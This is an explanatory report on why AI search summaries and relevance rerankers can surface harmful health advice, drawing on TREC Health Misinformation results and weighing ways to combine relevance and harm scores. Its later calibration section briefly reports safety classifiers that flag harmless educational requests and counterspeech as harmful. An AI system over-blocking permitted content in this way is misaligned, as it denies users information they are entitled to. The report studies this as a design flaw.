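The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11.0%. The researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites, so a claim taken from a YouTube video could look unsupported. If the missing pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also distorted the rate, because the figures on a page had often changed by the time the researchers saved it.

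Health overviews had the highest share of supported claims of any topic, at 94.8%. Google may apply stricter rules there. But the sample contained only 74 health overviews, because trending searches are mostly about sport and entertainment. About one health claim in nineteen still lacked support, and the average overview across all topics made about thirteen claims. Readers can discover such errors only by opening the sources. Overviews reduce clicks on ordinary results by 38%, according to a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen that Xu and colleagues cite.

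A claim can also be false even when a source supports it. The advice to eat rocks would have passed this test, because the satirical page contained it. Many of the summaries in the Guardian investigation might have passed too, if Google is right that good websites supported them. The method checks only what an overview includes, so it cannot detect when an overview leaves out the warning that someone with a normal result may still have liver disease.

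Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, using ratings by experts and members of the public. The sites that AI overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But the first three links, where people look most, scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources.

Xu and colleagues found, however, that the accuracy of the summaries was largely independent of the quality of their sources. Google could therefore choose only excellent pages and still publish unsupported claims.

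Neither this study nor the audit by Hu and colleagues followed what readers did next. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that outsiders currently cannot find out, because harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the company that provided it. For example, no public count of AI errors would include a patient who skipped a liver appointment after reading an incorrect summary.

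### Tests on children's accounts

Children see these summaries too. In July 2026 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, published tests of Google's AI Overviews and its conversational search, AI Mode. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* that the testers set up accounts for users aged 11 and 15 and turned on SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit results. They ran more than 2,600 searches and reviewed over 2,100 AI responses and sources.

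Common Sense Media rated the product "Unacceptable Risk". Its testers found invented information, instructions for making deepfakes and poor responses to searches about mental health crises, including one that directed the user to an outdated crisis hotline. They also criticised the AI for completing homework, which may harm learning but is much less urgent than giving someone the wrong crisis number.

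Google replied that many of the test prompts were "ambiguous and contrived" and did not reflect how people normally use Search. This is a fair objection to using the results to measure everyday risk. Testers who look for failures will find more of them than an ordinary child would, and the overall rating also covers other things, such as parental controls.

The objection is weaker for searches made in a crisis. A distressed 11-year-old may well type something ambiguous, and a system that children use has to cope with that. Google also knew, or could have known, from the account settings that these accounts belonged to children. Most searches don't come with the relevant fact about the reader.

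## Why does better relevance ranking often bring up harmful passages?

A relevance ranker ranks pages higher when they address the question, and pages with wrong advice often do so very directly. A better ranker therefore tends to bring up more harmful pages as well as more good ones. The clearest evidence comes from the TREC Health Misinformation track, a series of search experiments from 2019 to 2022. In 2021, one team added a neural reranker to BM25, a word-matching formula. The score for helpful results rose by half and the score for harmful results by about a quarter, according to Clarke, Maistro and Smucker's *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*.

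### Why misleading pages match so well

One of the test queries that year was "put ice on a burn". A page that recommends ice probably contains these words several times, and it matches the query's premise that ice belongs on a burn. A hospital's page is more likely to cover burns in general. It may recommend cool running water and mention ice only in a list of things to avoid, or not at all.

The track's grading instructions for this topic have the same imbalance. A page devoted to the benefits of ice gets the top grade, "very useful", because it discusses how well ice works on burns. A page that explains good burn care without mentioning ice gets only the middle grade, "useful", even though a reader who follows it will treat the burn correctly.

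Questions about odd remedies probably make this worse. One 2022 topic was whether WD-40, a household lubricant, helps with arthritis. Rheumatology clinics have little reason to mention WD-40, so most pages that mention both WD-40 and arthritis will come from people spreading the claim or debunking it.

A neural reranker uses more of a passage's text than BM25, which ignores words outside the query, such as "never". But this doesn't help much if the model has learned only to recognise answers. The reranker in these experiments was monoT5, which Pradeep, Ma and colleagues describe in *H2oloo at TREC 2020*. Given a query and a passage, it generates "true" if the passage is relevant or "false" if it is not, and the probability of "true" is the relevance score. For health pages, the model scores six-sentence passages, each starting three sentences after the previous one, and the page gets the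 score of its highest-scoring passage.

MonoT5 learned to rank passages by relevance from about 500,000 pairs of questions and relevant passages in MS MARCO, a dataset built from Bing searches, along with irrelevant passages. Pradeep and colleagues then trained it further on the dataset's medical questions. This made it better at identifying passages that answer medical questions, but the labels still did not record whether the answers were correct. A newer reranker built on a large language model may well encode the fact that ice is bad for burns, but training on relevance labels doesn't reward it for using that fact.

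### The TREC Health Misinformation track

The track's organisers worried that people who find misinformation useful make decisions that, in TREC's words, "waste money and put their health at risk". They wanted search methods that favour correct information, and a way to measure whether a method does so.

The track began in 2019 as the Decision Track, using a general web collection called ClueWeb12-B13. NIST's *2019 Decision (Health Misinformation) Track* describes how assessors judged each document's relevance, credibility and position on the treatment. The 2020 edition used news pages and questions about COVID-19, such as "Can gargling salt water prevent COVID-19?" (quoted in NIST's *Proceedings*). For 2021 and 2022 the organisers switched to more than a billion English web pages saved in April 2019. They used the raw text because the cleaned version was often missing section headers and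 other important material. A missing header probably caused the seizure snippet too.

Each of the 50 topics in 2021 had a short query ("put ice on a burn") and a full question ("Should I apply ice to a burn?"). Half the topics were about treatments that help, and the rest were about treatments that don't. The organisers judged whether each treatment helps from a source they considered credible. For ice on burns, they used a page from UW Health, a hospital group in Wisconsin. Seven research groups submitted 71 runs, each containing one ranked list per topic.

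NIST's assessors then read documents from near the top of these lists and gave each one up to three labels:

- **Usefulness:** would someone with this question find the document useful, very useful or not useful?
- **Supportiveness:** does the document support using the treatment, advise against it, or do neither?
- **Credibility:** is the source excellent, good or low in credibility?

The organisers determined each page's correctness afterwards by comparing its supportiveness label with their own answer, so the assessors did not need to judge it or know the right answer. A page that supports using ice on burns is incorrect, and so is a page that discourages an effective treatment.

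TREC (2021) told assessors to call a document useful even if they believed its information was wrong or could hurt the reader, because people misled by a page do find it useful. If a document was not useful, the assessors skipped the other two labels, on the reasoning that readers would ignore it. Every harmful document in the track is therefore also relevant. A ranker that reproduced the usefulness labels perfectly would put all the harmful documents near the top, and the labels would provide no basis for placing a correct page above an incorrect one with the same usefulness grade.

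"Harmful" in these experiments means a document gives incorrect advice. No one followed the advice in the experiments, so they did not measure actual injuries. The labels also don't reflect how serious an error is, so a page promoting a useless but safe herbal tea could count as much as one that keeps a reader from urgent treatment. All the topics concern health treatments, so the results may not carry over to other hazards, such as the penny challenge.

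### The preference order from 12 to −3

The organisers combined the labels into one order of preference. A document that is not useful has the value 0, and the others have these values:

| Correctness | Credibility | Very useful | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Excellent | 12 | 11 |
| Correct | Good | 10 | 9 |
| Correct | Low or not judged | 8 | 7 |
| Neutral or not judged | Excellent | 6 | 5 |
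| Neutral or not judged | Good | 4 | 3 |
| Neutral or not judged | Low or not judged | 2 | 1 |
| Incorrect | Low or not judged | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | Good | −2 | −2 |
| Incorrect | Excellent | −3 | −3 |

The values say only which document is preferable. A −3 is worse than a −1, but not three times as bad.

The track's order places a useless page above an incorrect one. Ordinary relevance grading does the reverse, because only the incorrect page answers the question. The experiment by Pogacar and colleagues supports the track's choice, because participants did worse with mostly incorrect results than with no results. They would have been better off with pages they could ignore. The choice is less obvious when an error is trivial and the reader urgently needs the rest of the page.

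Among incorrect pages, the order ranks the most credible as the worst. A careful reader may dismiss a stranger's forum post about ice, but has little reason to doubt a hospital page that says the same thing. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) likewise calls documents that are relevant, credible and incorrect a serious threat to users.

This ranking of incorrect pages is open to two objections. First, a site that sells fake cures may be wrong throughout and more dangerous to follow than an excellent source that gets one point wrong. Second, the labels overlap, because contradicting a well-known medical consensus is a sign of low credibility under the guidelines. Assessors who recognised an error were therefore likely to mark the page down to −1, so the pages at −3 are probably those whose errors they missed.

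In 2022 the organisers still ranked useless pages above incorrect ones but dropped the credibility label. Clarke, Maistro and colleagues explain in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* that the documents ranked worst that year were both incorrect and very useful. To rank the best documents, assessors instead compared correct, very useful pages and picked up to ten favourites for each topic.

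### How compatibility measures a ranking

The organisers scored rankings with compatibility, which compares a ranking with an ideal list. They didn't use the usual method, which adds up points for each good document and gives more to those near the top, because it ignores incorrect documents. They made two ideal lists for each topic. The helpful list contains every document with a positive value, best first, and the harmful list contains every document with a negative value, worst first. A good ranking closely resembles the helpful list and has little in common with the harmful one.

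The comparison uses rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*. It suits search results because it gives more weight to the top of a list and can compare lists that share only some of their items. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, compare the first $i$ documents of the actual ranking with the first $i$ of the ideal one, for every depth $i$. If $A_i$ is the share of documents that the two lists have in common down to that depth, then

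$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\left(A_1+p\,A_2+p^2A_3+p^3A_4+\dots\right)$$

The formula takes a weighted average of these shares over all depths, where each weight is $p$ times the previous one. The constant $p$, between 0 and 1, represents the reader's patience. At $p=0.8$, the first depth gets 20% of the weight, the second 16% and the third about 13%.

Documents with the same value can swap places, so there may be several ideal lists. Corsi and Urbano (2024) point out that such ties are common in search and that RBO's usual treatment of them is incomplete. Compatibility handles ties in the ideal list by using the version most similar to the actual ranking.

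Suppose a search for "put ice on a burn" finds four invented pages:

- A **hospital** page says to use cool water and never ice (value 12).
- A personal **blog** also correctly advises against ice (value 8).
- A home **remedies** site recommends ice (value −1).
- A **fitness** page claims that ice baths burn calories (value 0).

The ideal helpful list is hospital, blog. The ideal harmful list contains only the remedies page.

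Suppose the first search returns the pages in the order fitness, hospital, remedies, blog. At depth 1 this ranking shares nothing with the helpful list. At depth 2 it shares one document of two, at depth 3 one of three, and at depth 4 two of four. After that the overlap stays at two documents, so the share is $2/i$. With $p=0.8$, the helpful score is

$$0.2\left(0+0.8\cdot\tfrac12+0.64\cdot\tfrac13+0.512\cdot\tfrac24+\dots\right)\approx 0.28$$

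The first four depths contribute 0.17 and all the deeper ones together add 0.11. The same calculation with the harmful list gives 0.12.

A relevance reranker would notice that the fitness page has nothing to do with injuries and move it to the bottom. Each of the other pages moves up one place, including the bad one:

| Ranking | Helpful score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| First search: fitness, hospital, remedies, blog | 0.28 | 0.12 |
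| Relevance reranker: hospital, remedies, blog, fitness | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Best possible: hospital, blog, fitness, remedies | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The reranker has worked correctly, and the gap between the two scores doubles from 0.16 to 0.32, but the harmful score has also gone up. The best possible ranking would put a page about calories above a page that answers the question, which no relevance ranker would do.

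A low harmful score doesn't show that a system is helpful, since one that returned only irrelevant pages would score 0 for both harmful and helpful results. In the 2021 track, among the runs that used only a topic's query or question, the one with the lowest harmful score (0.022) had a helpful score of only 0.006.

### What happened when relevance improved

In 2021, the University of Waterloo team that built monoT5 submitted three runs that can be compared directly, because all three used the full question and none used any information about the right answer. The first used BM25 alone. Another, called mt5, reranked BM25's results with the medical version of monoT5.

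The mdt5 run added another reranker, duoT5, which compares two documents at a time and estimates which is more relevant. In the team's 2020 system, duoT5 compared every pair among the top 50 documents in both orders, or 2,450 comparisons per question. The team also submitted a safety reranker, Vera, but these three runs did not use it.

The compatibility scores below come from Clarke and colleagues' 2021 overview, and the average numbers of correct and incorrect pages among the first ten come from NIST's *Results*.

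| Run | Helpful score | Harmful score | Helpful minus harmful | Correct pages in top ten | Incorrect pages in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.007 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| mt5 | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.043 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| mdt5 | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.034 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

BM25's results were almost as close to the harmful list as to the helpful one. Both rerankers raised both scores, but they raised the helpful score more, so the difference between the two grew. Either reranker is better than BM25 by that measure alone, but readers would also see more bad advice.

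The rerankers seem to have brought up more harmful pages because they replaced useless and neutral pages with pages that took a position, while hardly changing the balance between right and wrong. Among the top-ten pages that were either correct or incorrect, about 57% were correct with BM25 and 58% with each reranker. These shares are approximate because NIST averaged the two counts over slightly different sets of topics. The net result improved largely because more of the pages that took a position were right than wrong. On a topic where most of them are wrong, the same reranker would probably make the net result worse.

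Adding duoT5 did less good. It raised the helpful score by 0.008 over mt5 and the harmful score by 0.015, so the net result fell slightly. These differences are too small to mean much by themselves, because the averages cover only 32 topics and a handful of unusual ones could shift them by 0.01. NIST's assessors ran out of time and judged only 35 of the 50 topics, and the organisers excluded three of those because the assessors had found no harmful documents for them.

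The main pattern appeared again in 2022 on 37 new topics. mt5 scored higher than BM25 for both helpful results (0.276 against 0.199) and harmful ones (0.194 against 0.149). This time duoT5 slightly lowered both scores. The exact figures can't be compared between years because the organisers had changed the labels.

However, a relevance reranker does not always increase harm. In 2021 the Webis group from Bauhaus University in Weimar also reranked BM25's results with monoT5, but used the standard version and the short queries. The helpful score rose only from 0.122 to 0.128, and the harmful score stayed at 0.145. Neither score changed much, which fits the idea that harm rises when a ranker gets better at finding pages on the topic.

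These figures probably overstate the danger of an average health search. The organisers chose half of the topics because the treatment doesn't work, and left out topics with no harmful documents. The figures also describe whole lists, so they don't show how often a harmful page came first, which is what matters for a voice assistant that reads out only one passage.

### The effect of the query's wording

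In its 2022 runs, the same team directly tested whether a relevance reranker follows the assumption in a query. The team asked GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to answer each topic's question with yes or no, and it was right for 86% of them. According to the run descriptions in NIST's *Runs*, GPT-3 then reworded each question to fit its answer, and monoT5 ranked documents for the new wording. In another run, the team reversed GPT-3's answers before the rewording, so most of the reworded questions assumed the wrong answer.

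The 2022 descriptions don't give examples, but in 2020 the team did something similar by hand. They turned questions of the form "Can X prevent COVID-19?" into statements such as "X can not prevent COVID-19" when that was the correct answer.

| What monoT5 received in 2022 | Helpful score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | 0.276 | 0.194 |
| A wording based on GPT-3's answer | 0.331 | 0.126 |
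| A wording based on the opposite answer | 0.218 | 0.270 |

With the same reranker, the harmful score fell by about a third for the mostly correct wordings. For the mostly incorrect ones, it rose by nearly 40% and overtook the helpful score. So monoT5 can distinguish documents that support a treatment from documents that advise against it, but it ranks text higher when it agrees with the query, whether the query is for or against the treatment.

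The 2021 runs support the same conclusion. When the team gave monoT5 the correct answer along with the question, the helpful score rose from 0.195 to 0.267 and the harmful score fell from 0.153 to 0.093. A real search engine would have to work out the correct answer first, and any mistake would shift the ranking toward harmful passages.

Query wording also made some difference to BM25. In 2021, the default version scored 0.122 for helpful results and 0.144 for harmful ones with short queries like "put ice on a burn", so its results were closer to the harmful list. With full questions like "Should I apply ice to a burn?", it scored 0.130 for helpful and 0.123 for harmful. Full questions also gave the better balance in 2022, although the harmful score was slightly higher with them (0.149) than with short queries (0.140).

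Presch's coffee searches showed the same tendency in Google's snippets. GPT-3's wordings may influence a ranker more than ordinary queries do, since most people don't type a complete claim into a search box. But people who do often already believe the claim, and if it is false, a ranker like monoT5 will tend to give them the worst results.

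## How can a relevance score and a harm score be combined?

The TREC results suggest that a ranker needs to estimate harm as well as relevance. A system that has both scores for every passage must still use them to choose one answer, and different rules can lead to different answers. Suppose someone searches for "what to do when someone has a seizure" and the system finds five passages. The passages and their scores are invented.

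| Passage | Relevance score r | Harm score h |
|---|---|---|
| A: a "do not" list that has lost its heading | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| D: a folk remedy | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| B: first-aid steps | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| C: when to call an ambulance | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| E: a definition of epilepsy | 0.55 | 0.01 |

Passage A resembles the seizure snippet from the University of Utah page, and a system that ranks by relevance alone would show it. Most people would want the system to show B, which is nearly as relevant and very unlikely to hurt anyone.

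### Thresholds, weights, products and limits

The simplest rule is to filter out passages whose harm score exceeds a threshold and show the most relevant one left. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter removes A and shows D, the folk remedy. At 0.4, it removes both A and D and shows B. The weakness of a filter is that it treats passages on either side of the threshold very differently, even when their harm scores are close. At 0.5, it treats D as if it had no risk, though D is nearly as risky as A.

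Engineers often set such thresholds by hand. According to notes in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a trial exhibit, Google engineers develop almost all ranking signals by looking at data, applying a mathematical function and working out which threshold to use. The notes concern ranking signals in general, not harm in particular.

A weighted score avoids the jump by subtracting harm from relevance:

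$$s=r-\lambda h$$

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much relevance the system gives up to avoid a given amount of harm. At λ = 0.1, A scores 0.86 and B about 0.84, so the system still shows A. At λ = 0.2, A falls to 0.80 while B stays at about 0.83. The two tie where the relevance gap equals the weighted harm gap, at λ = 0.08/0.57, or about 0.14. Above that, B scores highest until λ reaches 6, C scores highest from 6 to 23, and E scores highest beyond 23.

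A very large weight is also a mistake. With a weight above 23, the system shows passage E, a definition of epilepsy, instead of passage C to someone who is watching a seizure, because E's harm score is one percentage point lower. The harm score covers only harm that might result from seeing a passage and leaves out harm that might result from missing a better one.

The social network X ranks its feed with a weighted score of this kind. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the company's published code estimates how likely a user is to like, share, block, mute or report each post, among other actions. It then computes a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for the unwelcome actions.

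Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, tested the same formula for choosing which software tools to offer an AI agent. A tool that deletes files can match a request well and still be risky. Training a ranker for relevance alone raised the share of risky tools among the first five from 17.6% to 18.8%, a smaller version of the effect seen at TREC. Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 then cut the share to 10.0%. Ranking quality fell only from 0.558 to 0.526 on NDCG, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1.

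The researchers also added a filter to a weighted ranker, which cut the share of risky tools from 14.5% to 7.3%. But some tasks need a risky tool. The ranker trained only for relevance offered a suitable one for 66% of those tasks, compared with 40% for the ranker with both the weight and the filter.

A system can also multiply relevance by the probability of no harm, r(1 − h), instead of subtracting harm. In the example, B scores highest at 0.81, followed by C at 0.76, E at 0.54, D at 0.48 and A at 0.37. If the two scores were accurate probabilities and independent of each other, the product would be the probability that a passage is both relevant and harmless. They are unlikely to be independent, because a passage is most harmful when it looks like an answer. The product also has no weight to adjust, so a designer cannot make it stricter about harm.

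*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tests multiplication with a cruder estimate of risk, based only on the type of source. It multiplies each document's similarity to the query by, for example, 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. On ten health queries over 120 documents, the share of relevant documents in the first five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of deliberately misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and for two queries it went up. Ten queries are too few for firm conclusions, but scoring by source type also has a more basic problem. In the seizure example, if the same hospital had written both A and B, they would get the same multiplier and A would stay on top.

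The last rule is a constraint, which maximises relevance subject to a limit on harm. With the limit at 0.05, the system shows B. For a single answer, this is the same as a filter with a strict threshold. It differs from a filter when the limit applies to an average over a list of results or over many queries, because safe answers can then offset a risky one. If no passage meets the limit, the system needs a rule for whether to show an answer at all.

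### Why no weight ever picks the folk remedy

A filter at 0.5 shows D, but the weighted score does not show D at any weight λ. D beats B only when λ is below about 0.10, and it beats A only when λ is above about 0.27.

This seems odd at first, because no other passage is better than D on both scores. One passage dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The passages that nothing dominates form the Pareto front. A sixth passage with relevance 0.80 and harm 0.10 would not be on the front, because B is more relevant and less harmful. All five original passages are on it, since each gain in relevance comes with more harm.

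Suppose the passages are plotted as points, with harm on the horizontal axis and relevance on the vertical axis. Their convex hull is the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. One edge of the hull runs straight from B to A. At D's harm score of 0.45, that edge is at a relevance of about 0.90, while D's relevance is 0.88, so D lies below the edge, inside the hull.

Each point on that straight stretch corresponds to a system that shows A some of the time and B the rest. Showing A 74% of the time and B 26% of the time would give an average harm score of 0.45, the same as D's, and an average relevance of about 0.90. This mixture beats D by about 0.02 at every weight. Its weighted score is an average of A's and B's, so at least one of them must also beat D. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), which concerns drone scheduling, proves in general that no choice of weights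 can select a point inside the hull.

Such points are common in some settings. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) considers points scattered evenly at random over a square. When there are many points, a weighted sum can reach on average only between half and five-sixths of those on the Pareto front. In experiments it reached about 70%. Relevance and harm scores are not scattered evenly, so the share in a real search engine could be quite different.

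Other rules can reach every point on the front. *Multi-Label Learning to Rank through Multi-Objective Optimization* (Mahapatra, Dong and colleagues, 2022) compares several for training rankers. One is the constraint, which selects D if the limit is anywhere from 0.45 to just below 0.60. Another is the weighted Chebyshev rule, which scores each passage only by its worst failing and selects the passage with the lowest score. Suppose a passage's failings are its harm score and four times its shortfall from perfect relevance. The worst failings are then 0.60 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.48 for D, so the rule selects D.

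In this example, that is a reason to prefer the weighted score, since nobody is worse off for missing a folk remedy. But the missing passage could instead be a detailed guide to giving emergency seizure medicine, which is more useful than B and somewhat riskier. A designer who wanted to show that guide might find that no choice of weight would select it.

### When the scores are wrong

All these rules assume that the scores are calibrated. A harm score is calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the passages that score 0.60 lead to harm when shown. A ranker that only sorts by relevance doesn't need calibration, because only the order matters. *CREST* (2025), a study of search at the telecoms company Ericsson, points out that scores do need it once engineers add them together or compare them with a threshold.

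Harm scores can penalise good safety advice. First-aid pages often contain warnings, and a model can confuse mentioning a dangerous action with recommending it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on replies that quote misinformation to correct it. GPT-4, the best of them, labelled 10% of these replies as misinformation, and an older fake-news classifier labelled 98%.

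Current models are probably better at this, but the problem remains. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its classifier for unsafe prompts sometimes treats discussion of a sensitive subject as an endorsement of harmful behaviour. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) found that the controls sometimes blocked educational requests, including requests for advice on "how not to get hacked".

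Suppose B's warnings raise its estimated harm from 0.03 to 0.55, although the real risk is unchanged. The filter at 0.4 now removes B as well as A and D, so the system chooses C. The reader learns when to call an ambulance but not how to keep the person safe until it arrives.

The weighted score can do worse when the model overestimates the harm of the safe passage, B. At λ = 0.2, B's score drops from 0.83, which had ranked it first, to 0.73, and the dangerous list, A, returns to the top with 0.80.

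Underestimating A's harm has a similar effect. A model that tends to score hospital text as safe might give A a harm score of 0.10. A would then pass a filter at 0.4, and even with B's score correct, λ would have to exceed about 1.1 for B to rank above A. The limit of 0.05 would still exclude A, but not if the model scored hospital text as slightly safer.

Models also differ in the kind of mistake they make. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave a range of models the same set of about 1,400 items from seven safety tests. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small models from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current models, but they show why a threshold that suits one model may fail with another.

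All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy, pulls extreme probabilities towards 0.5 using the same formula for every item. It cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But it could not correct B's mistaken 0.55, which would remain above D's 0.45, because it preserves the order of the scores and never moves one across 0.5.

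*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that a safety model that reasons before answering put 99.8% of its scores at almost exactly 0 or 1. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 would therefore give nearly the same results. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that some of the most accurate safety classifiers had less reliable confidence scores and made more errors at confidence levels above 90%.

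A well-calibrated harm score can be wrong in a new setting where the share of harmful passages is different. About half the items in Hu's test were harmful, far more than in an ordinary collection of web pages. Suppose that in such a mixture, passages with a score of 0.60 lead to harm 60% of the time. If only one passage in a hundred is harmful, and harmful and harmless passages otherwise look the same as before, passages with that score lead to harm only about 1.5% of the time. An engineer who applied a limit of 0.05 to the uncorrected scores would throw out many safe passages. *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026) makes the same point about relevance scores, whose calibration holds only for the definition of relevance and the share of relevant passages used to fit it.

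Relevance scores are often poorly calibrated as well. In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared several rerankers' scores with human judgements and found that none of the rerankers was calibrated. One was Jev, a commercial model whose maker promises calibrated probabilities. Assessors had judged only 66% of the passages it scored above 0.9 to be relevant. A correction with two adjustable numbers removed much of the error without changing the order of the results.

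When relevance is combined with a second score, though, such a correction can change which answer the system shows. Suppose it lowers A's relevance from 0.92 to 0.81 and B's from 0.84 to 0.66. A's lead grows from 0.08 to 0.15. With the original harm scores and λ = 0.2, A now scores 0.69 and B 0.65, so the system goes back to showing A. Engineers who recalibrate the relevance score therefore need to choose λ again.

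### Choosing weights from guardrails

The weight λ is hard to choose directly because few people have a view on how many points of relevance a point of harm is worth. It is easier to set a maximum level of harm, which engineers call a guardrail, and then look for a value of λ that keeps the system within it.

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe how YouTube does this for its recommendations. ACT, short for Automated Constraint Targeting, looks for the smallest weights that keep every secondary measure at or above its guardrail:

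$$\min_W \lVert W\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad S_i(W)\ge\varepsilon_i \text{ for every } i$$

Here $W$ is the list of weights, $S_i(W)$ is the level of the i-th measure when the system ranks with those weights, and $\varepsilon_i$ is that measure's guardrail. Small weights keep the ranking close to the original. The formula can include a limit on harm if one of the measures is the share of harmless results.

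To estimate each $S_i(W)$, YouTube shows two randomly chosen candidate videos in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests and records how people respond. ACT then rescores these pairs with different weights. For each weight, the estimate is the average of the measure over the higher-scoring video from each pair. ACT tries a grid of weights, keeps those that meet the guardrail and selects the smallest. It repeats the whole process regularly, for example every day.

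The five seizure passages show how this works for a single weight. They form ten pairs, and the table gives the average harm score of the ten winners at each weight, along with the passage that comes first overall.

| λ | Average harm score of the winners | Passage shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.341 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.284 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.168 | B |

If the guardrail is an average harm score of at most 0.20, the search stops at λ = 0.3, and the system shows B. If the guardrail is 0.35, it stops at 0.1, and the system shows A. The method saves engineers from guessing a weight, but someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

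ACT works reasonably well in practice. Chang and colleagues deliberately changed a YouTube model in a way they knew would lower a secondary measure. In live tests, the measure fell by 13.4% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with ACT. Across 100 earlier experiments, the estimates from random pairs had a correlation of 0.82 with results on the live site. The paper describes the measure only as a property of the videos, so the result shows that ACT can hold a measure fairly steady, not that it reduces harm.

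ACT would also be difficult to use for dangerous answers because it involves showing people random pairs. That is acceptable when the worst outcome is a dull video, but with the seizure passages it would mean showing A to some people during an emergency. A search company would probably have to rely on expert judgements of the passages instead, and these may not predict what happens to readers.

Offline estimates can differ greatly from live results. In *Let the Agent Steer*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adjusted the ranking weights for recommendations at Shopee, an online shopping company. Over seven rounds in one country, the estimated gain in sales rose from 18.2% to 41.6%, while the change on the live site ranged from −3.6% to +9.2%. They point out that a disappointing result can have two causes, which need different corrections. When live results exceed a harm limit, either the estimates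 were too optimistic or the penalty for harm was too small.

### What an average limit can hide

Guardrails like YouTube's apply to averages, and an average can look safe while a small group of people gets dangerous answers. Suppose a system answers 1,000 queries under an average harm limit of 0.01. For 985 of them, the answer has a harm score of 0.001. The other 15 are seizure queries, and the system answers each with A, which has a harm score of 0.60. The average is 0.009985, just inside the limit. If the scores are right, about nine of those 15 searches will lead to harm.

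ACT would not correct this, because it sets a guardrail's weight to zero when the original ranking already meets that guardrail. The system would then rank by relevance alone and show A to everyone who searched for help with a seizure.

The experiment by Li and colleagues contains a milder case. With the weighted penalty, an average of 13.8% of the top five tools were risky. For tasks that called for a risky tool, the figure was 37.7%. Some of those tools were necessary, so not all of the risk was avoidable, but the average alone doesn't show how concentrated it was.

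A harm score also doesn't measure how bad the harm would be. A 10% chance of a mild rash gets a higher harm score than a 1% chance of death. *BingoGuard* (2025) grades harmful text by severity, with levels up to "extreme risk". A designer could multiply the probability of each outcome by its severity, or set a much stricter limit for answers that could kill someone.

A limit on each individual answer would stop A at 0.60 however safe the other 985 answers were, but only if the model gave A a high harm score. A separate limit on the average harm score for seizure queries would be another safeguard, which engineers could check against labelled examples if they had enough of them.

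De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, show how many with a method called conformal risk control. They use it to choose a filter threshold that limits the share of unwanted videos in recommendations. If $\hat R$ is the average unwanted share in $n$ labelled examples and α is the limit, the threshold must satisfy

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

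The second term is a safety margin to account for having only $n$ labelled examples. If new cases resemble the labelled ones, this margin keeps the unwanted share within the limit on average, however good the ranker is.

The guarantee still covers only the average across all users. In tests on data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, a single threshold affected users differently depending on how often they reported videos. De Toni and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold separately for different users where there is enough data. To guarantee a limit of 1%, the formula requires at least 99 examples, even if none of them contains anything harmful. With only the 15 seizure queries, the safety margin alone is 6.25%, so no threshold could guarantee that limit.

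## When does removing passages outright work?

Removal works best when a passage is useful to almost nobody and someone can identify it reliably. A filter then protects readers well and discards little useful material. Many of the dangerous answers described so far come from passages that fail at least one of these conditions. For example, the list behind the seizure snippet was good advice on its own page, and recognising a bad home remedy requires medical evidence from outside the passage.

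### The case for a fixed rule

A weighted score lets relevance make up for danger. In the five-passage seizure example, the list without its heading stayed on top when the harm penalty had a low weight, because it matched the query so well. A filter removes a passage flagged as dangerous, however relevant it is. This matters most when someone searches for the dangerous material itself, such as a method of suicide, because the most harmful pages are then the most relevant, and a penalty would have to be larger to outweigh their relevance.

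A filter is also easier to audit than a penalty. A company can record which page it removed, when and why, and anyone can check by searching for the page. The effect of a penalty depends on the competing passages, so the same page might come first for one query and eighth for another. Retraining the ranker can change both positions even if the harm score stays the same. Removal also gives the page's owner a definite decision to contest, whereas an owner whose page drops from third place to thirtieth may never learn why.

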